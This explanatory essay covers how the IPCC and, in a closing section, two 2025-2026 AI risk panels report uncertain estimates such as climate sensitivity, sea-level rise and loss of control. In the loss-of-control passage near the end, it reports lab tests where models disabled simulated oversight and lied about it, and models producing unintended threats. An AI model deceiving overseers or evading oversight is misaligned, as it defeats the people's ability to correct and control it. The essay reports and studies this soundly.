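| Combined | 3 | 2.5–4 | 2–5 |

The authors chose 2°C as the lower end of the very likely range, which had broad support, especially from evidence on physical processes and the instrumental record. Only the emergent constraints directly gave an upper end of 5°C. Because this method was fairly new and reused data from the other lines of evidence, the authors checked what the upper end would be without it. Sherwood and colleagues had not used it as a separate line of evidence, and their upper limit was also close to 5°C.

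The evidence for the likely range was patchy, so the authors placed each end about halfway between the best estimate of 3°C and the corresponding end of the very likely range, 2 to 5°C. The resulting likely range of 2.5 to 4°C is therefore less of a separate finding than it appears, although it closely matches the 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C from the formal calculation.

The authors gave all figures to the nearest half degree, as earlier reports had. The central values for the four lines of evidence average about 3.15°C, taking the midpoint where the table gives a range, and this rounds to 3°C. Rounding made agreement easier, since an author who favoured 2.8°C and one who favoured 3.2°C could both accept 3°C. It also makes it hard to rule out that the authors were partly anchored on the 3°C that Charney's group had published 42 years earlier. But they moved both ends of the range, which they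 would have had less reason to do if they had only been deferring to tradition.

The agreement between AR6 and Sherwood and colleagues is weaker confirmation than it looks. Four of the chapter's twelve lead authors, including Forster, had also worked on the 2020 assessment. The two groups used much of the same evidence and made some of the same judgements about it.

AR6 considered widening its final range to allow for deep uncertainty, meaning errors that nobody had thought of. It had already widened the ranges for individual lines of evidence for this reason. It decided against doing so again because all four lines were unlikely to be biased in the same direction and the result did not depend on any one of them. Either claim would have been hard to defend in 2013.

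### The hot models

AR6 was the first IPCC assessment to leave the climate models' own sensitivities out of its calculation of ECS. The newest generation of models, CMIP6, had sensitivities from about 1.8 to 5.6°C, with a wider spread and a higher average than in CMIP5. AR6's Technical Summary includes these values in its figure summarising the evidence, but only for comparison.

Several of the models simulated too much warming because modellers had tried to improve them. Satellite data had shown that earlier models misrepresented clouds containing both ice and liquid water outside the tropics. Correcting this made the clouds more realistic, but in some models it also strengthened the cloud feedback. A model with more realistic clouds can therefore give a worse estimate of sensitivity if the old error had been offsetting another.

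Forster and colleagues excluded the models' sensitivities mainly to avoid counting the same information twice, because models had already helped to estimate forcings, feedbacks, the pattern effect and past temperatures. They also doubted that the collection of models was a fair sample, partly because modelling groups may adjust or discard a version that gives strange results.

They then tested the hot models against observations. Some could match the total warming since 1850 because strong aerosol cooling offset their high sensitivity. Aerosol cooling had changed less since the 1970s, and most models with a sensitivity above 5°C warmed too much over that period. The few that had simulated the last ice age or past warm climates also failed to match the temperatures reconstructed for those periods. The authors still would not reject a model for its sensitivity alone, and thought the hot models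 were useful for studying severe outcomes.

This decision also changed the projections of future warming, which AR5 had centred on the model average. AR6 used simple climate models calibrated to the assessed values of ECS, TCR and forcing, so its projections rested on the same judgement as its best estimate.

Researchers who averaged the CMIP6 results themselves did not benefit from this. In *Climate simulations: recognize the 'hot model' problem* (2022), Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues warned that such averages exaggerated future warming. They recommended using only models whose TCR was in AR6's likely range, or describing impacts at a given level of warming instead of at a given date.

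### Arguments for a lower value

Nicholas Lewis, whose low estimates had featured in the dispute over AR5, challenged the new consensus in *Objectively combining climate sensitivity evidence* (2022). He kept Sherwood and colleagues' equations but corrected what he considered errors in their likelihoods, and replaced their prior with one computed from the structure of the problem. He then revised many of the inputs. His median was 2.16°C, with a 17–83% range of 1.75 to 2.7°C and a 5–95% range of 1.55 to 3.2°C.

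Most of the reduction came from the inputs, including a smaller pattern effect, rather than from the statistics. The dispute is therefore largely about which studies to trust. Lewis showed that a series of defensible choices that each lower the result can together lower it by almost a degree, more than the tests by Sherwood and colleagues suggested. But his median is slightly below the 2.2°C that AR6 considered a likely lower limit from the instrumental record before any correction for the pattern effect. Accepting his median means believing that the correction is small and that AR6's energy-budget estimate of 2.5°C is also too high.

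Evidence from the last ice age later gave Lewis's side some support. In *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) applied the pattern effect to the coldest part of the ice age. Ice sheets had concentrated the cooling in the middle and high latitudes, where feedbacks amplify temperature changes more. The planet therefore responded more strongly to ice-age forcing than it would to CO2 alone, and earlier studies of the period had overestimated climate sensitivity as a result.

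With this correction, the ice-age evidence alone gave a median of 2.4°C. Cooper and colleagues then combined it with the other evidence and found 2.9°C, with a 66% range of 2.4 to 3.5°C and a 5–95% range of 2.1 to 4.1°C. Their central estimate was close to that of Sherwood and colleagues, but the top of their 5–95% range was more than half a degree lower. Accounting for the pattern effect lowered estimates from the ice age, although it had raised those from the historical record.

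### Arguments for a higher value

James Hansen, whose models had supplied the upper bound of the Charney report, argued for a much higher value. In *Global warming in the pipeline* (2023), he, Sato and colleagues used newer reconstructions in which the last ice age was colder than scientists had long thought. They found 1.2°C of warming for each W/m² of forcing. With 4 W/m² for doubled CO2, this gives an ECS of 4.8°C, with a 95% margin of ±1.2°C.

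The result depends strongly on how cold the ice age was. Hansen and colleagues used a cooling of about 7°C, the cold end of AR6's range of 5 to 7°C. With the same forcing, a cooling of 5°C would give an ECS of 3.4°C. Their calculation also treats forcing from ice sheets as equivalent to forcing from CO2, the assumption that Cooper and colleagues found to be wrong.

In *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025), Hansen and colleagues reached about 4.5°C by another route. They argued that aerosols had offset more warming than the IPCC estimated, so the climate must be more sensitive to have warmed as much as it did. As evidence, they cited new rules in 2020 that cut sulphur pollution from ships. They estimated that the resulting loss of reflective particles and clouds had added about 0.5 W/m² of forcing. Several other studies put the effect at 0.1 to 0.2 W/m². If those estimates are right, the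 shipping rules provide little evidence about whether the IPCC has underestimated the cooling from aerosols.

### Earth's energy imbalance

Both sides also have to account for a rapid rise in the planet's energy imbalance. According to *Earth's Energy Imbalance More Than Doubled in Recent Decades* (Mauritsen and colleagues, 2025), it went from about 0.6 W/m² in the mid-2000s to about 1.3 W/m² in recent years, a steeper increase than most climate models had produced.

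Much of the increase comes from the planet absorbing more sunlight. If clouds are thinning because the world is warmer, the cloud feedback may be stronger than AR6 assumed and ECS higher. Falling aerosol pollution or natural variability could also have reduced the clouds, in which case the trend would provide much less information about sensitivity.

*Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (Myhre et al., 2025) used the trend to test climate models. Models with a sensitivity below 2.5°C failed to reproduce the satellite measurements for 2001 to 2023, particularly the separate changes in absorbed sunlight and emitted heat. This is evidence against Lewis's value, but it is not conclusive because the record covers only two decades and the models might share an error in aerosols or sea temperatures.

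Another study weakened one of AR6's arguments against high values, which used warming since the 1970s as an emergent constraint. In *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints on climate sensitivity*, Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024) found that even highly sensitive models matched the observed rate of warming when given the observed pattern of sea temperatures. The hot models may therefore have warmed too fast because they got the pattern wrong rather than because their sensitivity was too high. Recent warming would then be consistent with a wider range of ECS than AR6 inferred from it.

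The ice-age work lowers the upper end of the range, the satellite record counts against the lowest values, and the study of recent warming removes some of the support for the upper limit. None of these results gives a strong reason to move the best estimate far from 3°C, but the upper limit of 5°C is still the least secure part of AR6's statement.

The IPCC will next assess this evidence in its Seventh Assessment Report. Governments agreed on the outlines of the three main volumes in early 2025, and the IPCC named the authors that August. Governments had still not agreed on a timetable by the end of the year, though the physical science group planned to finish its volume in 2028.

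## How the IPCC described outcomes outside its ranges

In AR4 (2007) the IPCC gave a best estimate of ECS but none of sea-level rise. Its sea-level ranges for the end of the century left out any future acceleration of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Many readers took the top of the highest range, 59 cm, for the worst case. In AR6 the IPCC described some severe outcomes beyond its ranges, including a sea-level rise of nearly 2 m by 2100.

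### Sea level in AR4

AR4's Summary for Policymakers lists temperature and sea level in one table. Three of its six emissions scenarios follow, with changes from 1980–1999 to 2090–2099.

| Scenario | Warming, best estimate (°C) | Warming, likely range (°C) | Sea-level rise, model-based range (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 (lowest) | 1.8 | 1.1–2.9 | 0.18–0.38 |
| A1B | 2.8 | 1.7–4.4 | 0.21–0.48 |
| A1FI (highest) | 4.0 | 2.4–6.4 | 0.26–0.59 |

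The IPCC gave no best estimate in the sea-level column and did not call the ranges there "likely". According to the column heading, the ranges exclude "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

On RealClimate (2007), a blog run by climate scientists, the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf broke down the central figures for sea level rise in the highest scenario. Warmer seawater expands and adds 28 cm, and glaciers outside the two big ice sheets add 12 cm. The ice sheets make no net contribution, because extra snowfall outweighs surface melting and removes 3 cm, while faster ice flow adds 3 cm. The total is 40 cm.

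The 3 cm for ice flow was an assumption. Glaciers at the edges of Greenland and Antarctica had recently sped up, and nobody could yet model this properly. The IPCC estimated that the acceleration had added about 0.3 mm a year to sea level between 1993 and 2003, and assumed that this contribution would continue at the same rate. It also tried two other assumptions. If the acceleration faded over the following decades, the rise would be 2 cm smaller. If ice flow increased in proportion to warming, the top of the range would be 10 to 20 cm higher. The IPCC called all three assumptions illustrative and could not say how likely any of them was.

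The sea level ranges cover the central 90% of the model results. The IPCC had used such results to assign a likelihood for temperature, but it declined to do so for sea level because the observational records were shorter and less certain, and the methods for projecting ice loss had errors of unknown size. The known contributions to sea level rise also added up to 0.7 mm a year less than the measured rise from 1961 to 2003, so the projections might have been too low.

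In the Summary for Policymakers, the IPCC warned that it could not exclude larger values and that it understood ice flow too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper bound for sea level rise. Nine months after the summary came out, the IPCC was blunter in the Synthesis Report, which governments approved on 16 November 2007, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *27th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-27)* (2007). In the report's *21st century global changes*, the IPCC added that the upper values of the ranges "are not to be considered upper bounds for sea level rise".

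### How 59 cm became a ceiling

Newspapers and blogs reported in early 2007 that the IPCC had cut its projection of sea-level rise from 88 cm, the top of its 2001 range, to 59 cm, and some gave the new figure as 43 cm. Rahmstorf explained on RealClimate why the IPCC's 2001 and 2007 reports were not comparable, and his figures allow a rough conversion between them.

| | Top of the range (cm) |
|---|---|
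| 2001 report, as the media quoted it | 88 |
| Without its extra allowance for ice on land | 70 |
| For 2095 instead of 2100 | 65 |
| With a 90% range instead of a 95% range | 62 |
| AR4 | 59 |

Differences in what the IPCC counted explain 26 cm of the apparent 29 cm cut. Its expectations had hardly changed, and it had become less certain about the ice sheets. The 2001 figure did not cover a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet either, because the IPCC considered one very unlikely this century at the time.

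Rahmstorf thought that a rise of more than 1 m was possible. He started with the 59 cm, then added about 20 cm for ice flow and another 15 cm because the sea-level projections did not cover the warmest temperatures in the same table. The total of about 94 cm does not account for the models' tendency to underestimate past sea-level rise.

He had also been a member of the German delegation at the Paris session that approved the summary. The delegation proposed taking the ice-flow assumption out of the table, so that the ranges would include only the better-understood contributions, but the proposal found no support. The authors objected, among other things, that they could not recalculate the numbers quickly. The change would have made the table more consistent, but it would also have lowered the 59 cm slightly, and journalists who had ignored the column heading would probably have quoted the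 lower number.

In the IPCC's defence, Solomon and colleagues argued in 2008 that AR4 had openly stated that scientists had no consensus on how large the effect of fast ice loss might be. Skeptical Science contrasts their reply with criticism from glaciologists and oceanographers. They were right about the text, and a careful reader would have seen the warning. But people quoted the table, which used one assumption about ice flow, while the more worrying assumption was left in the paragraph below it.

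AR4's sea-level ranges left out the main disagreement, so they covered less than most readers wanted to know. AR5 gave no best estimate for ECS, but its range did cover the disagreement between the lines of evidence.

### Why the authors gave no figure for West Antarctica

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by several metres. In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) studied how the IPCC's view of the ice sheet changed between 2001 and 2007 by interviewing people involved and analysing IPCC documents.

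In 2001 the IPCC judged that the ice sheet would remain stable until 2100. For the longer term it gave an upper bound on how fast the ice could disappear, but stressed that this figure was highly uncertain. While the IPCC was preparing AR4, new satellite and field observations showed parts of the ice sheet losing ice relatively fast. These observations undermined the earlier judgment, but they did not lead to a new estimate because the models did not reproduce them. The IPCC concluded that experts did not agree well enough for it to assess how likely a rapid disintegration was, and it also dropped the long-term projection.

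The IPCC authors told O'Reilly and colleagues that the new data were the main reason. O'Reilly and colleagues accepted this but thought the IPCC's organisation had made the problem worse. AR4 had new writing teams and a new chapter structure, and the way the IPCC divided the people and the subject between chapters accentuated the uncertainty. No interviewee mentioned pressure to reach a consensus.

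Other groups had published numbers despite similar doubts. Working Group II, which covers the effects of climate change, reported in its volume of AR4, with medium confidence, that a warming of 1 to 4°C would melt at least part of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly the West Antarctic one, over centuries to millennia and raise sea level by 4 to 6 m or more. Another volume of the same assessment gave no such figure.

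O'Reilly and colleagues thought the IPCC authors might have been right not to force a consensus that did not exist. As an alternative, they suggested publishing the range of possible numbers and making the disagreement plain. The climate scientist Judith Curry, a frequent critic of the IPCC, preferred that option. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), she found no misconduct, but blamed overconfidence in 2001 and the failure in 2007 to explain clearly what had changed. She wanted the IPCC to include every plausible scenario, even rough calculations, with a qualitative likelihood if possible.

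The IPCC had already calculated the effect of ice flow growing with warming. It could have put the resulting increase of 10 to 20 cm in a separate column of the table without claiming to know its probability. Publishing every estimate does have a drawback, because rough calculations then appear next to well-tested ones.

### The case for describing severe outcomes

Rowan Sutton, an AR5 lead author at the University of Reading, complained in *a simple proposal to improve the contribution of IPCC WGI* (2018) that Working Group I's AR5 report on the physical climate still gave key quantities almost entirely as likely ranges. For outcomes outside those ranges, it gave only a likelihood such as "very unlikely", if it mentioned them at all. He thought this encouraged policymakers to ignore such outcomes, when they should care about risk, which he measured as likelihood multiplied by impact.

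A calculation with invented damage figures shows what he meant. Suppose ECS has the probabilities in the table, which fit AR6's ranges, and damage either doubles or triples with each extra degree of ECS. Each row uses one typical value of ECS: 1.8, 2.3, 3.1, 4.4 and 5.8°C.

| ECS | Probability | Share of expected damage if damage doubles | Share if damage triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 5% | 1% | 1% |
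| 2–2.5°C | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| 2.5–4°C | 66% | 48% | 30% |
| 4–5°C | 12% | 22% | 23% |
| Above 5°C | 5% | 24% | 44% |

Values above 5°C and values below 2°C each have a 5% probability, but the high values account for 24 to 44% of the expected damage and the low values for very little. An assessor who calls both "extremely unlikely" leaves out this difference. If damage only doubles with each degree, the middle of the range still contributes the most to expected damage. Sutton acknowledged that the result depends on the assumed shapes of the probability and damage curves.

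He proposed that Working Group I describe a "physically plausible high-impact scenario" for each of a few key quantities. Each scenario should be consistent with all the evidence and have much larger effects than anything in the likely range. The authors would separately assess how likely the scenario was and what would follow if it came true, with a confidence level for each assessment. For example, they might have little idea whether an ice sheet will collapse but know fairly well what a collapse would do.

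Sutton wrote three examples using only material already in AR5. The first was an ECS of 6°C, which would take warming well above 2°C by 2100 in every scenario except the lowest-emissions one. The second was the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat northward. The third was a partial collapse of the Antarctic ice that rests on land below sea level, which could add several tenths of a metre to sea level this century.

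He wanted these scenarios to have a probability of 10% or less, and thought greater precision would achieve little. His Antarctic example does not meet this condition, because AR5 called the collapse only "unlikely" (a probability of up to 33%).

Sutton expected critics to call such scenarios scaremongering, and suspected that fear of this charge was one reason earlier reports had concentrated on the likely range. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues had argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to err toward less dramatic conclusions. If so, a rule requiring them to describe severe outcomes would correct an existing bias. But they would have to choose which outcomes to describe, and someone determined to alarm readers could abuse that choice.

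Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues made a related proposal in *Storylines* (2018). They defined a storyline as a physically self-consistent account of past events or plausible future ones, with no probability assigned in advance. The researcher instead asks what would drive the events and whether those causes are plausible. Shepherd and colleagues thought that people grasp a risk more easily as an event than as a probability, and that a planner can start from a weak point, such as a flood barrier, and work backwards to the conditions that would overwhelm it.

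The proposals differ on whether every scenario needs a probability. Sutton wanted a rough likelihood for each one, because nobody can multiply likelihood by impact without it. Shepherd and colleagues were more worried about false precision. A storyline without a probability avoids false precision, but the planner must then decide how much to spend on preparing for the event without an estimate of how likely it is.

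### AR6's definition

The IPCC adopted a common framework for risk in AR6. It also paid more attention to severe outcomes in Working Group I and used storylines to describe some of them. Arias and colleagues define low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes as those "whose probability of occurrence is low or not well known" but whose effects on society and ecosystems could be large. They give deep uncertainty as an example of when a probability is not well known. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on how a process works or how probable its outcomes are.

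The definition of "low-likelihood" outcomes also includes outcomes whose probability is not well known. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an ice-sheet collapse this century at 1%, another puts it at 30%, and neither can show that the other is wrong. The collapse would qualify, even though nobody has established that it is unlikely. A reader who sees only the label would naturally assume that its probability is known to be low.

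The IPCC had a practical reason to include both kinds of outcome, since requiring a demonstrably low probability would have excluded the ice-sheet processes that caused the trouble in AR4. A more accurate name would still have helped, because AR6's two main examples were of different kinds. The IPCC could put an approximate limit on the probability of very high warming, but not on the probability of rapid ice loss.

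### The high-warming storyline

AR6's high-warming storyline covers outcomes above its very likely range, which for equilibrium climate sensitivity ends at 5°C. The Summary for Policymakers, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, gives the very likely ranges for warming by 2081–2100, relative to 1850–1900.

| Emissions | Best estimate (°C) | Very likely range (°C) | The storyline begins above |
|---|---|---|---|
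| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 1.8 | 1.3–2.4 | 2.4°C |
| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | 2.7 | 2.1–3.5 | 3.5°C |
| High (SSP3-7.0) | 3.6 | 2.8–4.6 | 4.6°C |
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 4.4 | 3.3–5.7 | 5.7°C |

In each emissions scenario, the high-warming storyline starts about 30% above the best estimate of warming. It is defined to have a probability of no more than about 5% for any given emissions. The storyline matters even if governments cut emissions sharply, because the best estimate for low emissions is below the 2°C limit, while warming in the storyline is well above it.

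In the Technical Summary's box on this storyline (Box TS.3), Arias and colleagues explain what would have to be true for ECS to exceed 5°C. Clouds would have to amplify warming strongly, and reconstructions of past climates would have to be substantially wrong. Also, aerosols must have hidden a lot of past warming, or the pattern effect must be large, or both. The IPCC considered each of these conditions unlikely or very unlikely but could not rule any of them out. Unlike the 5%, this list shows which research findings would make the storyline more credible, such as strong evidence of greater aerosol cooling.

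The global average also understates the warming where people live. Allan, Arias and colleagues expect land to warm 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as the ocean surface, and the Arctic to warm more than twice as much as the global average. Land covers about 29% of the planet, so these ratios imply that 5.7°C of global warming would mean an average of roughly 7 to 8°C on land and more than 11°C in the Arctic.

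The high-warming models also produce much larger regional decreases and increases in rainfall than the average of all models, according to Arias and colleagues. This is partly because opposite changes cancel in an average. If one model makes a region 30% drier and another makes it 30% wetter, their average shows no change, and a water company that plans for the average is unprepared for either. Chapter 4 of AR6, on projections, found that many changes in this high-warming storyline exceed those associated with the best estimate of warming by up to 50% or more.

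The IPCC built the storyline from the hot CMIP6 models. This is defensible, because the models provide physically consistent detail about a very warm world, and the IPCC did not count them as evidence that such a world is likely. But if the models get the response of clouds wrong, they may get regional rainfall wrong too, so the regional details deserve less trust than the point that high sensitivity brings larger changes everywhere.

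A severe outcome could also occur without high climate sensitivity. Allan, Arias and colleagues had medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation will not collapse before 2100. A collapse would very likely make Europe drier, shift the tropical rain belt south, and weaken the African and Asian monsoons. It could happen at a global temperature well inside the very likely range. Like Sutton's scenarios, the IPCC's statement separates the chance of the event from its consequences.

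### The sea-level storyline

For very high emissions, AR6's likely range of sea-level rise by 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 m, relative to 1995–2014. The IPCC had medium confidence in this range, which accounts only for ice-sheet processes that researchers understand reasonably well. It added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150.

| | AR4, highest scenario | AR6, very high emissions |
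|---|---|---|
| Central value | None | 0.77 m |
| Range | 0.26–0.59 m, no likelihood given | 0.63–1.01 m, likely |
| Beyond the range | 0.1–0.2 m more if ice flow grows with warming, larger values possible | Approaching 2 m (low confidence) |

The numbers are not directly comparable because the scenarios and baseline periods differ, but the presentation clearly changed. In AR6 the IPCC drew the storyline as a dashed line above the shaded ranges on the sea-level graph in the Summary for Policymakers, so even someone who looked only at the graph would see it.

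The storyline has four parts, which could reinforce one another.

1. **Ice shelves break up early.** Ice shelves are the floating edges of the ice sheet, and they hold back the glaciers behind them. Warm seawater thins them from below. Meltwater on the surface runs into cracks and forces them open, a process called hydrofracturing.
2. **The ice edge retreats down a slope.** Much of West Antarctica rests on ground below sea level that gets deeper inland. As the edge retreats, it reaches deeper water and thicker ice, and thicker ice flows out faster. The retreat can then sustain itself. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability.
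3. **Ice cliffs collapse.** Where a shelf has gone, the remaining ice may end in a cliff too tall to bear its own weight. Its collapse could expose another tall cliff behind it. Glaciologists call this marine ice cliff instability.
4. **Greenland loses ice faster than expected**, through both surface melting and faster flow.

AR6's chapter on oceans and ice found that the processes in this storyline could together add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. The IPCC quantified the storyline using a survey of experts and a model that includes collapsing ice cliffs. Including these put the 83rd percentile of sea level rise by 2100 at 1.6 m and the 95th at 2.3 m. The IPCC did not present these percentiles as real-world probabilities because it had low confidence in the methods behind them.

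Projections of sea-level rise from Antarctica differ greatly. *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* (2025) notes that most models project only a few tens of centimetres by 2200, even with very high emissions. One model, with strong ocean warming, hydrofracturing and collapsing cliffs, projects 5 m. Averaging these projections would produce a figure that no group of researchers defends.

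The same study weakened part of the case for the highest estimate. The modellers had designed their simulations partly to explain high sea levels in the last interglacial, a warm period around 125,000 years ago. Sea salt in an Antarctic ice core now indicates that the Ronne Ice Shelf, next to West Antarctica, stayed in place through most of that period. This seems inconsistent with simulations in which West Antarctica lost both its ice sheet and its large shelves. West Antarctica could still have lost substantial ice on land, and fast warming in the future may not follow the same course.

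More recent modelling suggests that researchers can be surer of the eventual outcome than of its timing. *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties in the future evolution* (2025) combined two ice-sheet models and calibrated them against observations. In the simulations, very strong warming early in this millennium made the eventual collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet virtually certain. With net-zero emissions well before 2100, East Antarctica avoided substantial losses, but widespread retreat in West Antarctica was still possible. For a city deciding when to replace its flood defences, the uncertainty about timing matters most.

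### What a planner gains from a storyline

Suppose engineers offer a coastal town three designs for a sea wall. An ordinary wall protects against 1 m of sea-level rise and costs 100. A wall on stronger foundations also protects against 1 m and costs 115, but the town can raise it later for another 50. A wall built for 2 m from the start costs 180. If the sea rises by more than 1 m, replacing the ordinary wall costs 200.

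| Design | Cost if the rise stays below 1 m | Cost if it approaches 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wall | 100 | 300 |
| Stronger foundations | 115 | 165 |
| Built for 2 m now | 180 | 180 |

A planner who has only AR6's likely range, which tops out at about 1 m, might never ask for the second design. The storyline gives the planner a reason to ask for it and to monitor Antarctic ice shelves, whose break-up would be a sign that the town may need to raise the wall.

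Stronger foundations cost 15 more but save a net 135 if the sea approaches 2 m, so they are worth buying if the chance of that exceeds 15/(15 + 135), or 10%. (The calculation ignores flood damage and the lower cost of later spending in today's money.) The planner only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 10%, but cannot reliably tell from AR6, even with the storyline. The planner can reject the 180 design without knowing the probability, because it is more expensive than the second design in both cases.

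In *Sea-level projections representing the deeply uncertain contribution of the West Antarctic ice*, Bakker, Wong and colleagues (2017) instead published several probability distributions for sea level, to show how much the result depends on controversial assumptions about West Antarctica. The town could then check whether the chance of exceeding 1 m is above 10% under each assumption. If the answer is the same every time, the experts' dispute does not affect the decision. Otherwise, the planner at least knows which assumption matters. The disadvantage is that each distribution looks as precise as one based on good evidence, and a user may simply pick a favourite.

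### Forecasts, caveats and actual use

In 2007, readers of AR4's table overlooked a warning that had no prominent number. Storylines carry the opposite risk, because people can quote "2 m by 2100" as though the IPCC expected it. That figure assumes both very high emissions and rapid ice loss. If someone gave very high emissions a 10% chance, and rapid ice loss a 10% chance under those emissions, the probability of reaching 2 m that way would be 1%. A headline that omits the emissions scenario therefore exaggerates the risk, even if it mentions the low confidence.

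Other readers may dismiss the storyline because it is labelled "low confidence" and "low-likelihood". In everyday speech "low confidence" sounds like "probably false", so an official could take the two terms as two reasons to ignore the storyline. The IPCC would have reduced this risk by stating next to the number that it does not know the probability.

Planners have used severe sea-level scenarios, though this provides little evidence about storylines as such. In 2022 a US federal task force drew on AR6's projections to produce five scenarios for coastal planning, the highest reaching 2 m by 2100. It also gave planners the probabilities that the IPCC had been reluctant to endorse. It put the chance of exceeding 2 m at less than 1% without the low-confidence ice processes, even for 5°C of warming, and at several percent with those processes and very high emissions.

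London's planners had worked with an extreme case before AR6. For the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, they checked that flood defences could cope, if necessary, with a rise in extreme water levels of up to 2.7 m, though they did not build for that level. They also set out a sequence of measures that they could bring forward if the sea rose faster than expected. This is how Sutton and Shepherd hoped people would use severe scenarios. But the planners may have needed only a high number to test against, which a simple worst-case figure could have provided without an account of how the ice might collapse.

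## How AI panels reported conflicting estimates in 2025 and 2026

Two international bodies assess AI risks in roughly the way the IPCC assesses the climate. The *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025 and again in February 2026, and a United Nations (UN) scientific panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. The UN panel gave no probability of an AI catastrophe and defined no scale of likelihood or confidence. But it chose one central estimate for productivity, although the forecasts it listed differed by far more than the 2013 estimates of climate sensitivity. The 2026 Safety Report published some conflicting forecasts side by side, but described the likelihood of humans losing control of AI only as uncertain.

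### Who writes and who agrees

World leaders called for the Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project, leads a team of more than 30 writers and is ultimately responsible for the text. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. Other researchers, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also reviewed drafts, and the writers used the comments where they thought it appropriate. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government.

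The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and later appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) is the panel's first publication. The panel's members claim a "broad consensus" on the content, but the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point.

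| | IPCC | Safety Report (2026) | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Scientists chosen by the IPCC's bureaus | A team led by Bengio | 40 appointed members |
| What governments do to the text | Approve the summary line by line | Their nominees comment on a draft | Nothing, according to the panel |
| What participants endorse | Governments and authors agree on the summary | Nothing as individuals | The findings broadly, but not every point |

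Bengio defended this distance from governments at the launch of the UN report, arguing that truth gets distorted when it mixes with political preferences, according to the United Nations transcript. He gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. The 2013 approval session only partly supports him, because Saudi Arabia's intervention there made the summary more open about possible faults in the models.

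The UN panel also started without procedures like the IPCC's, which require authors to set out differing views. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution instead. The panel's leaders therefore had to write its rules themselves.

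The two AI reports are not independent. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, served as senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report on several points, including the "evidence dilemma" that policymakers may act badly if they don't wait for good evidence and too late if they do. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears, as it was between AR6 and Sherwood and colleagues.

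### Words without a scale

The UN panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Someone who thinks the chance is 0.1% and someone who thinks it is 60% could both agree with that sentence. In a United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio said that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is true at any probability above zero. The IPCC similarly said in AR4 that it could not exclude a climate sensitivity substantially above 4.5°C, but it also gave a best estimate and a likely range.

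Bengio and colleagues use words such as "likely" and "plausible" in their executive summary without defining them there or in the introduction. For example, they write that AI will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. Here "likely" may have its everyday meaning, as it did in the IPCC's 2001 report, rather than refer to a defined probability.

The AI panels distinguish risks by the kind of evidence behind them. Robust empirical evidence supports concerns about harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity, while the case for some future risks depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This resembles the evidence half of the IPCC's confidence scale, but the panels don't rate how far experts agree.

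### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on research published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. They divided the problem into three questions.

1. **Capability.** Could a system deceive its overseers, work alone for long periods and survive attempts to shut it down? In laboratory tests, models that had to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then lied about it. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, which they would need to do to copy themselves.
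2. **Propensity.** Would a system use those capabilities against people's intentions? Some models have produced threats that nobody intended, but it is unclear whether this foreshadows anything worse.
3. **Deployment.** Would the system have access to critical infrastructure, and permission to act there? A customer service chatbot has far fewer opportunities to do harm than a system that can create new computing resources.

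Bengio and colleagues say the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control remain uncertain, and they list the lack of "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps in the evidence. Their breakdown of the risk still has some of the value of the IPCC's high-warming storyline, because readers can see which findings would make the risk more credible, even without a probability.

The UN panel's discussion is shorter and more alarming. The panel claims that the risk of losing control of "one or more AI agents" grows significantly as systems gain agency, and that current oversight cannot manage that risk adequately. But it does not give a starting level of risk, and a risk that triples could go from 0.1% to 0.3% or from 20% to 60%.

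The UN panel does not repeat the Safety Report's judgement that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. This may be because it used evidence up to May 2026, or because it means something milder by loss of control. A single agent that ignored an instruction to stop might count under the UN panel's wording, but would not meet the Safety Report's definition if someone could switch it off. Readers who compare the two reports on loss of control may therefore be comparing different things. Sherwood and colleagues solved this problem for climate sensitivity by first settling on one definition.

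### Biological misuse

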